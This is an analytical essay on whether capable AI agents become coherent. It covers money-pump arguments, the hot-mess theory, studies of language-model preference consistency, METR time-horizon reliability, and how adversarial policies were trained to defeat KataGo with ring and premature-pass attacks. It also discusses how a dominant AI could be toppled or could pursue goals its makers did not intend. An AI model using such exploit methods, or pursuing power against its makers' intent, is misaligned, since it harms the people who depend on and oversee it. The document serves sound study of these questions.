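Thornley objects that no theorem proves the claim Omohundro and Yudkowsky rely on. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about losses or exploitation. Dutch book arguments are, but they concern beliefs rather than preferences. For example, someone who thinks that heads and tails each have a 60% chance will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays €1 on heads, and another 60 cents for one that pays €1 on tails, so they spend €1.20 and always get back €1. The complete class theorem identifies which policies avoid needless losses, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.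 The case for coherent preferences therefore rests on money pumps, which depend on assumptions about how the agent chooses.

Thornley challenges one such assumption by considering agents with incomplete preferences. Suppose someone can't rank a Fabergé egg against their long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg doesn't settle the matter, so they aren't indifferent between the two. They might swap the egg for the album, then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, and so lose a dollar for nothing. They can prevent this by never choosing an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. Having given up the egg, they would refuse the egg minus a dollar. Refusing doesn't go against their preferences, since they don't prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album. Thornley shows that the rule never makes agents act against their preferences if they look ahead, know what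 offers are coming and have no cycles among their strict preferences.

Gustafsson doubts that breaking such a rule at the second swap would be irrational. But the rule can be useful in a contest even if rationality doesn't require it, because an agent that follows it keeps its dollar.

The coffee drinker has cyclic strict preferences and so needs a stronger defense. One option is what philosophers call resolute choice, which here means adopting a plan to refuse every offer and sticking to it even when C is available. Gustafsson objects that a person who still prefers C then would be acting irrationally by refusing it. If adopting the plan changes the person's preferences instead, they avoid the money pump only by giving up the cycle, and Gustafsson concludes that "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". This is a good reply to the claim that cyclic preferences are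 rational, but the drinker avoids going broke in either case. Many people who can't resist spending in a shop protect their money by leaving their wallet at home.

### Why competition tolerates some incoherence

Successful organisations can have cyclic preferences for a long time. Bales gives the example of a company board that decides by majority vote. Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Each member's preferences are consistent, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each time by two votes to one. Governments can cycle in a similar way as parties replace one another. Firms and states face harsh competition, yet many have kept these methods of deciding. Bales infers that the danger of exploitation is small in practice or that the methods' benefits outweigh it, though he admits such examples are only suggestive.

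He also argues that consistency protects an agent less than it seems to. In real life, people mostly take advantage of others through fraud, better information, economic power or threats of violence, and a perfectly consistent agent is vulnerable to all of these.

Making a system more consistent also takes effort that developers could instead spend on improving, say, its financial reasoning. And if an agent distinguishes situations finely enough, working out fully consistent choices takes more computation than any machine could manage. Bales therefore expects pressure toward consistency to be strongest in situations that an agent meets often and in which others are likely to exploit it. If he is right, even very capable agents will remain somewhat incoherent despite competition.

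### When a leak becomes a barrier

Whether the remaining losses stop an agent from becoming dominant depends on how large they are and who collects them. In a hypothetical example, an agent and its rival start out equally rich. Each period, the agent's wealth grows by 5% before losses, but it loses some percentage of its wealth to exploiters. The rival's wealth grows by 2% per period, and it loses nothing.

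| Agent's leak per period | Who collects it | Agent's wealth after 100 periods | Rival's wealth after 100 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | outsiders | 50-fold | 7-fold |
| 1% | the rival | 50-fold | 29-fold |
| 1.5% | the rival | 31-fold | 31-fold |
| 2% | the rival | 19-fold | 31-fold |

In the first row, the leak only reduces the agent's own wealth, and the agent ends up about seven times as rich as a rival that never makes a mistake. If outsiders collect the losses, the agent stays ahead as long as it leaks less than 3%. If the rival collects them, a leak of 1.5% leaves the two level, because the rival gains every coin the agent loses.

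The illustration assumes that losses occur at a steady rate, but a money pump can run as fast as the victim will trade. At one trade per second, the coffee drinker would be down to the last coin in 99 seconds, and no realistic growth rate could make up for that. A crude limit, such as spending no more than one coin a day on swapping cups, would keep the loss small. An incoherent agent can therefore survive without becoming coherent if it limits how much it can lose from any one mistake.

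### Mistakes that a weaker rival can't see

An agent only has to be unexploitable by the rivals it faces. Bales, citing Yudkowsky, suggests that an AI living among humans might need to avoid only the inconsistencies that humans can exploit. It would look perfectly coherent to them, even if a more intelligent observer could see how to exploit it.

Go offers a way to test how safe it is to have faults that weaker rivals can't see. In this board game, players surround territory and capture each other's stones, and programs play far better than people. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Each attacker practised against copies of KataGo that did not learn from the games, starting with weaker early versions and moving on to stronger ones as it improved. The attacker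 could also query KataGo's neural network for its response to any position, but it couldn't look inside the network.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against a version that didn't search ahead, though its training used only 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. Once KataGo followed a simple rule against premature passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 of its games.

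Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against the version with that rule. This attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo misjudges the danger to such rings. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the threat only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a search setting that makes it much stronger than the best humans. With about 2,400 times as much search, which can take over an hour per move on good home computers, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

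The attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but the attacker is a poor Go player and loses even to human amateurs. This is a cycle in who beats whom, not in preferences. KataGo always plays to win, but it misjudges rings.

These results support Yudkowsky's point only in part. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness, so people without special tools had evidently missed it. But a search using 14% as much computation as KataGo's training found it. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, then studied the attacker's games and, playing unaided, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose. Finding a weakness may therefore take far more resources than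 using it.

### Defences against known and unknown attacks

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. An updated version then won all 50 test games against the original attacker, even with little search. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker about 50% more training, and it won 47% of games against the same version of KataGo, even when KataGo used far more search.

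*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The table shows how new or retrained attackers did against these defences. "Search" is the number of search steps the defender takes per move, and KataGo is superhuman from about 64 steps.

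| Defence | Attack | Search | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 version | makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 version | a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
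| Vision transformer | a retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attacks except the first use rings. People find the variants about equally easy to defend against, but a program that has learned to handle one kind of ring can still fail against another. The attacks also took fairly little computation. The one that makes KataGo give away stones took 6% as much as training its target, and the newly trained attacker in the fourth row took less than 5%.

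The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. Protecting a program against an attack that doesn't change takes little computation, and after nine rounds KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers in the series. The newly trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 search steps won just 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a program. Finding those attacks is the obstacle, because training the attackers in the nine-round experiment took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. The newest network the team attacked dates from May 2024, so the win rates may not apply to later versions.

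### When dominance protects a hidden weakness

The Go attackers had advantages that rivals of a dominant agent might lack. They could practise on an exact copy of KataGo that never changed, play as many games as they liked against it, and lose without punishment. A dominant agent can guard its copies, refuse to play and punish failed attempts. If it controls most of the computers, it can also deny rivals the computing power they need to search for its weaknesses. Dominance can protect an agent from money pumps too, because a rival can't offer B and C to an agent that already owns them.

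Secrecy may not protect an agent if its rivals can practise on similar ones. Wang and colleagues' attacker had trained only against KataGo, but it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. People have since used the ring attack to beat FineArt, whose code is not public. Rivals of a dominant agent might practise on an earlier version of it, or on a public system built in the same way.

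A success rate of 3.5% may be enough if many rivals try, since 20 independent attempts have about a 51% chance of producing at least one success. That assumes the agent learns nothing from failed attempts. In Go, blocking a known attack is much easier than finding a new one, so an agent that notices and survives the first attempt may be able to block the other 19.

A hidden weakness is therefore most likely to topple a dominant agent if one successful attack is decisive. A Go player who loses one large group of stones usually loses the game, but a ruler with reserves may lose a province and then correct the mistake. Rivals also have a better chance before the agent becomes dominant, while it still has to trade with them and they can study it.

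A dominant agent can still suffer losses that no rival causes. Bales notes that events alone can lead an agent with inconsistent preferences through a series of choices that leaves it worse off. Suppose an unchallenged ruler prefers a canal to a road, a road to a railway, and a railway to a canal. If they act on each preference in turn, they will keep replacing one with another and paying for the work each time.

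## Whether more capable agents are also more consistent

A ruler who keeps tearing up canals for railways and railways for roads might eventually notice the waste and stop. If intelligence helps agents find and correct such faults, the agents most able to gain power will also be the most consistent. But if intelligence creates new faults instead, an agent can easily be both very powerful and seriously irrational.

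Omohundro's prediction that AI systems will rewrite themselves to remove exploitable faults is one version of the first view. In 2019, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger gave the name "convergent rationality" to the general idea that agents tend to become more rational as they learn and reflect, even if nobody designed them to be. He wasn't convinced, and pointed out that Omohundro's argument assumes an agent that is already rational enough to want to correct itself. A program that labels photographs may keep getting better at it without examining its own choices.

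Sohl-Dickstein predicted the opposite in 2023. His "hot mess theory" holds that agents generally become less coherent as they become more intelligent. He reasoned that coherence is a very strict requirement, since everything a system does must serve one goal, and that it gets harder to meet as the system becomes more complex. A thermostat meets it easily because it does only one thing.

### Ranking intelligence and coherence

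To test his theory, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them together listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He didn't tell them his hypothesis.

The more intelligent one set of raters considered an entity, the less coherent the other set generally considered it. This was true of living creatures, human organisations and AI models. Raters also judged AI models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

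These are the opinions of a small group with similar backgrounds, and Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot. The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, perhaps because the question combined several ideas, including how well an entity's behaviour fits a single fixed utility function and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. Someone who wants a career, a family and time for music may seem to lack a single goal without undermining any of the three. People may also find intelligent creatures less coherent only because their behaviour is harder to understand, as a crow's is compared with a sea anemone's.

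Even if the survey is right, less coherent agents may still be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 300 that applies only half of it coherently would then have an effectiveness of 150, compared with 80 for an agent with a capability of 100 that applies 80% of it.

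### Whether a powerful agent could misread its own goal

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore argued in 2014 that some kinds of irrationality would keep an agent from ever becoming powerful. His paper *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* discusses a thought experiment in which an AI programmed to make humanity happy forces everyone onto a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure. The AI would know that people were begging it to stop, and that nearly everything humans have said about happiness counts against its plan. To go ahead, it would have to trust its own conclusion over this evidence. Loosemore argued that a machine that reasoned this way would make equally absurd mistakes about everything else, so it could never become capable enough to force a drip on anyone.

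The usual reply is that an agent can understand what its makers meant without being motivated by it. Rob Bensinger put this in the title of a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. Couples can know that sexual desire evolved because it leads to children and still use contraception. An AI could likewise predict correctly that its makers would hate the drip and still go ahead, because their approval was never its goal. Its grasp of physics or strategy needn't suffer.

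Loosemore's argument is stronger against an AI that is trying to do what its makers meant. Working out what people mean takes much the same skill as predicting what they will do, so an AI that failed badly at one would probably struggle with the other. But a gross error can be confined to one area. The Go program KataGo misjudges rings of stones so badly that amateurs can exploit it, yet it outplays professionals in ordinary games. A fault that impaired everything an agent did would keep it weak, so a powerful agent's faults are more likely to be narrow or to affect only what it does with its power.

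### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study Sohl-Dickstein co-authored, measured how AI models fail instead of asking people for their opinions. Most of the models were large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. The team gave each model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

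Bias is how far the average result is from the target, and variance is how much the individual results scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the variance divided by the total error. This ratio is 0 if a model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures are entirely inconsistent.

The calculation is simplest for programming tasks, where a test of the model's code either passes (1) or fails (0). If a model passes a test with probability p, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Here are three examples:

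| Passes in 30 attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 15 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 27 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

For a set of tasks, the team divided the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. For multiple-choice questions, they used a similar split based on the probability the model gave each answer.

The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They answered difficult science questions (GPQA) and general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repaired real software in 500 tasks from SWE-bench, and answered questions on topics such as being shut down. The experiments date from summer 2025, and stronger models have since appeared.

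### Longer reasoning, harder tasks and larger models

Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length on every kind of task. Questions that took more reasoning were also harder, so difficulty might explain the increase. Hägele and colleagues therefore took attempts at the same question and compared those with more reasoning than the median to those with less. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. The same was true of software repairs that took more actions.

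This doesn't prove that thinking longer makes a model erratic, because being unsure could cause a model both to think longer and to vary its answers. When the team used a setting that lets models reason for longer, accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

The effect of model size on error-incoherence depended on question difficulty. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Larger models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. Results were broadly similar for Gemma 3 and Llama 3, except that Llama 3's error-incoherence did not rise with size on the hardest MMLU questions.

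Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models ended up closer to the target, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. They conclude that these models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

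### What the variance share leaves out

The main criticism of the study is that error-incoherence doesn't measure how often an agent fails. Suppose one agent is wrong 2% of the time, with 90% of its error coming from variance, and another is wrong 40% of the time, with 30% coming from variance. The first counts as much less coherent, but it reaches its goal 98% of the time, compared with 60% for the second. The first agent's results also vary less in absolute terms, with a variance of 0.018 compared with 0.12.

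For a single programming test, the formula makes error-incoherence equal to the pass rate p, because variance divided by error is p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p. A model that improves from passing half the time to passing 90% of the time therefore becomes less coherent by this measure, and a broken program that never passes scores as perfectly coherent.

A good strategy can also score worse on this measure than a bad one. In matching pennies, a player who tosses a coin loses half the rounds at random and has an error-incoherence of 50%. A player who always shows heads has an error-incoherence of zero, even though they lose every round to an opponent who has noticed.

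A longer task can raise an agent's error-incoherence without making its aims any less consistent. Suppose an agent always passes nine tests and always fails a tenth, so its error-incoherence is zero. On longer versions of these tests, it has more chances to slip and passes each of the nine only 90% of the time. Its error-incoherence is then 43%, though it is still trying to do the same thing.

Bias does not show that an agent is pursuing a goal of its own. A child who always forgets to carry the one makes consistent errors but isn't trying to get sums wrong. Small models may likewise be biased only because they lack the ability to do better.

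Hägele and colleagues say they set out to study what errors look like rather than how often they occur. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* still calls the measure "incoherence", but the revised paper uses the narrower "error-incoherence". In a revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the measure's relationship with intelligence as "inconsistent" and call its link with longer tasks their most robust finding. They also acknowledge that they can measure bias only where there is a clear target, so the method reveals little about hidden or open-ended goals.

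They still expect AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. They imagine an AI that is trying to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Their theoretical argument is that only a tiny fraction of the ways a complex system could behave amount to pursuing a fixed goal. But only a tiny fraction of possible word sequences are grammatical English, and language models write it very well because developers train them to. Consistency therefore takes effort to achieve, and developers who want AI to complete long projects have a strong reason to make that effort.

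If AI systems depart from their intended goals in random ways, separate copies are less likely to work together toward a goal their makers didn't intend. That would make accidental takeovers less likely. But it doesn't show that an AI trained to gain power would be bad at it, because power would be its intended goal.

Inconsistent errors may be less of a handicap than consistent ones. They are hard for rivals to exploit, and they shrink when an agent makes several attempts and combines the results. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to the science questions, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged. If 60% of an agent's error came from variance, averaging ten answers would remove more than half of the total error. If only 30% did, it would remove about a quarter. Averaging doesn't work for actions that an agent can take only once.

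### Preferences that fit a single ranking

A study of language models' stated preferences, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), seems to support convergent rationality. The researchers asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented pairs in both orders so that a habit of picking the first option wouldn't look like a preference.

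They then tried to fit each model's choices to a single ranking. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for wavering. The predicted chance that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If x's average is one point higher and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

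Larger models' preferences fit such rankings better and formed fewer of the cycles that make a money pump possible. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, whereas choosing by coin toss would produce cycles a quarter of the time. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

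One result in the same study points the other way. The team asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum later. Larger models' choices fitted hyperbolic discounting better. This pattern is also common in people, and it can make them change their minds as time passes. Suppose an agent divides the value of a payment by 1 + 0.1t, where t is the delay in months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,400 in six months, which it values at $875. But if both payments are two years further away, it values them at $294 and $350 and prefers to wait. Once those two years have passed, it will prefer the $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues didn't test whether models reverse their choices in this way, but an agent that did would abandon its own plans.

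### Whether the rankings hold up

Almost any set of choices without cycles will fit some ranking, so a harder test is whether the ranking predicts new choices. A model that prefers protecting a rare frog in one valley to opening a museum should also prefer protecting the frog everywhere to opening the museum. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (*Incoherent Values?*, 2026) tested this with 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. They wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

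The 16 model configurations they tested passed 59.5% of these comparisons on average. When asked directly which of two versions was better, they agreed with the intended order about 97% of the time, so they understood the scale but didn't apply it consistently. Size brought no steady improvement within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, though reasoning helped:

| GPT-5.4 version | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
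|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning didn't help every model; GLM-4.5-Hybrid's score fell from 79.5% to 70.7%. The gains in the GPT-5.4 family are compatible with Hägele and colleagues' finding that errors are less consistent in longer attempts. That finding concerns attempts in which a model happened to reason for longer than usual. When they allowed models to reason more, errors also usually became slightly more consistent.

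The test is strict, because one small reversal among seven versions is enough to fail. If reversals were independent, an average score of 59.5% would mean a reversal at about one in twelve steps between versions. But a model also passes if improving an outcome makes no difference to its choices, so the test is lenient in that respect. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1% with reasoning, but its choices changed very little from one version to the next, so part of its apparent consistency may come from not responding to the improvements.

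Preferences also change with the task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no such task. The models ranked 50 outcomes in broadly the same order across contexts, but their exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region they treated as equal to one life in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. In a separate test, the models compared countries on six traits. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five, was the most sensitive to context. Its choices differed significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons between contexts, compared with 15 for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model. Some of this may be sensible adaptation, since a good writer also takes a different tone on Reddit than in a newspaper. But an agent that valued lives differently depending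 on what kind of document it was writing would find it hard to stick to one aim.

Even a consistent ranking of outcomes may have little influence on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) found that rankings fitted to seven models' choices predicted further choices with 94.4% accuracy. To test whether the models would also work harder for outcomes they ranked highly, the study asked them to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

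The models could have done better, since judges preferred their work 76.8% of the time when Zhou and Ackerman urged them to make an effort. Work for plainly harmful causes won only 40.5% of its comparisons with work done for no stated cause, so what the sponsor would fund also had some effect on quality. The experiment covers only short pieces of writing, but it suggests that a model can rank outcomes consistently without working to bring them about.

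### Different kinds of consistency

These studies measure different things, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. Hägele and colleagues measured whether a model makes the same error each time it attempts a task. Mazeika and colleagues measured whether its choices fit one ranking, and Zhou and Ackerman measured whether that ranking motivates its work. Sohl-Dickstein's raters judged something broader, which may include all of these.

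An agent can do well on one measure of consistency and badly on another. The coffee drinker with cyclic preferences makes the same choices every time, so they have no variance, but no ranking fits them. KataGo lost 97.3% of one set of games to the ring attack. If each game counts as an attempt at the same task, its error-incoherence is only 2.7%, although it fails consistently because of a blind spot rather than a different goal. A language model can rank 500 outcomes without cycles and still fail at software repairs in a different way each time.

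Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate what a person would pay for various items, and found that no single utility function could reproduce the answers. This shows that the models' beliefs about someone else's preferences are inconsistent, but not that their own preferences are.

A model can be very capable and still markedly inconsistent, since some of the most capable models in these studies failed many of the tests. But the evidence doesn't show that inconsistency generally grows with capability, and on some measures it shrinks. Omohundro's prediction also remains untested, because none of these experiments gave a model the chance to find and repair its own inconsistencies. Developers may not wait for models to do this themselves, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest using their test as a training signal, which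 would reward models directly for consistent preferences.

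## Carrying out long plans with unreliable steps

An agent with perfectly consistent preferences can still fail to get what it wants if its plan is long and it sometimes slips. Imagine a plan of 100 steps in which any failure ruins the whole plan. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its failures are independent, its chance of completing the plan is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

With 99.9% reliability the chance is 90%. With 99% reliability and 1,000 steps, the agent succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts.

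The same arithmetic makes small improvements in reliability valuable. An agent that gets each step right with probability p has an even chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln p steps without an error. This is about 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%, so a gain of less than one percentage point allows plans ten times as long. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this to argue that progress in language models can look slow on short tasks while the length of the tasks they can complete grows very fast.

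They also tested whether the risk of error stays constant from step to step. They gave models both the plan and the facts they needed, so the models only had to carry out a long series of simple steps. Larger models completed more steps, even when smaller ones were nearly perfect at a single step. But accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because models became more likely to make mistakes when they could see their own earlier ones. Larger models still had this problem, but letting models reason before answering helped.

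### A constant rate of failure

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each task takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which METR's fitted curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, and an agent usually needs much less time than the human. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills any single step required.

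The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of these results. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however far it has already got. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is its 50% horizon. Radioactive atoms decay by the same formula, so Ord calls T₅₀ the agent's half-life. To find the length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, one sets S(t) to 0.8 and solves for t:

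T₈₀ = T₅₀ × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 × T₅₀

If an agent has a 0.8 probability of completing each third of a task, it completes the whole task with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51.

Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent that has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. An agent is highly reliable only on tasks much shorter than those it completes half the time. If it completes 40-hour tasks half the time, it completes tasks of about 35 minutes 99% of the time and tasks of about three and a half minutes 99.9% of the time.

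Ord suggests that agents fail this way because long tasks have many parts that must all go right, and because agents recover poorly from mistakes. People seem to do better. In METR's data, they completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would then predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20%. This may mean that people correct their errors, or only that the data mix people of different ability.

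### How the model compares with METR's measurements

These are results from METR's original set of tasks:

| Model | Measured 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |

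Ord used the Sonnet figures and considered them close enough to his prediction, given the noise. The GPT-5 figures come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum comment that relays METR's report, and the Opus figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two later models fall well short of the predicted 80% horizon. From GPT-5 to Opus, the 50% horizon more than doubled, but the 80% horizon hardly changed.

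A mixture of easy and hard tasks could explain this even if the failure rate stays constant during each task. Suppose an agent's half-life is 1 hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate falls to 80% at about 40 minutes and to 50% at about 3 hours, a ratio of 0.22. The hard tasks shorten the 80% horizon, and the easy ones slow the decline in the success rate on longer tasks. Ord mentions this possibility in a footnote.

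Repeated runs of the same tasks suggest that tasks do differ this much. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had had an independent 50% chance of success on every run, only about 3% of tasks would have had the same result all six times.

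The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. All three of the 80% horizons in the table fall within this range, where a slight change in a model's success rate can greatly lengthen or shorten its horizon.

### Whether the risk falls during a task

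An agent whose risk of failure falls as it works would be better suited to long plans than Ord's model implies, because it would probably finish once it got through the early stages. By February 2026, Ord had concluded that AI agents' failure rates do decline this way. Zhao (2026) objects in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves can't show this, since tasks of unequal difficulty produce the same curve.

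Zhao looks instead at how often an agent succeeds twice at the same task. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the risk falls during a task, the second hour is safer than the first, so the two-hour task is easier than the one-hour task done twice. Zhao estimates that for the most capable models, the two-hour task was typically harder, because succeeding twice at a one-hour task was about as likely as succeeding once at a task of 80 to 85 minutes.

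This could mean that errors accumulate, as they did in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, or that a task's difficulty for AI grows faster than the time people need to do it. The analysis depends on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm, and the result disappears on METR's newer task set if one keeps only the tasks that METR timed people on. Zhao suggests testing agents on the same task cut to several lengths.

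The question matters most for plans that need high reliability. For Claude Opus 4.5, Ord's formula gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while a curve of the kind METR fits, drawn through the two measured horizons and extended to 99%, gives about seven seconds. Both figures are extrapolations. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, including very short ones.

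### Newer measurements

The longest horizons are the least certain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of METR's hardest tasks. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, whose 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By Ord's rule, that model's 80% horizon would be at least five hours. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's chart for 80% success shows much lower performance than the one for 50%, and that a model that appears to have outgrown the tasks can therefore still have plenty of room to improve.

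In November 2026, METR published longer and more open-ended tasks with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

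Agents succeed less often at real work than on METR's benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. If the failure rate were constant, as in Ord's model, and the mix of tasks stayed the same, doubling the length of the tasks would reduce a 46% success rate to about 21%, a steeper decline than OpenAI's estimates show. The mix of tasks may again be the reason, since the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

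These figures are OpenAI's own, but they imply a 50% horizon of only two or three hours on real research. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate how long a task AI can handle in practice. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, and none met the group's standard for an employee, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

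### Checking, retrying and voting

The calculation at the start of this section assumed that nobody corrects any errors. If the agent checks each step, catches 90% of its mistakes and redoes those steps, only about one step in 1,000 goes wrong unnoticed. Its chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%, the same as if it had become ten times more reliable. It repeats only about one step in 100, though the checks also take time.

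Saving progress matters even more on longer plans. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time, and an agent notices every mistake at once but has to restart from the beginning each time. It will need about 173 steps on average to complete a 100-step plan, and more than two million to complete a 1,000-step plan. If it can resume from the last correct step, it will need about 101 steps for the shorter plan and 1,010 for the longer one.

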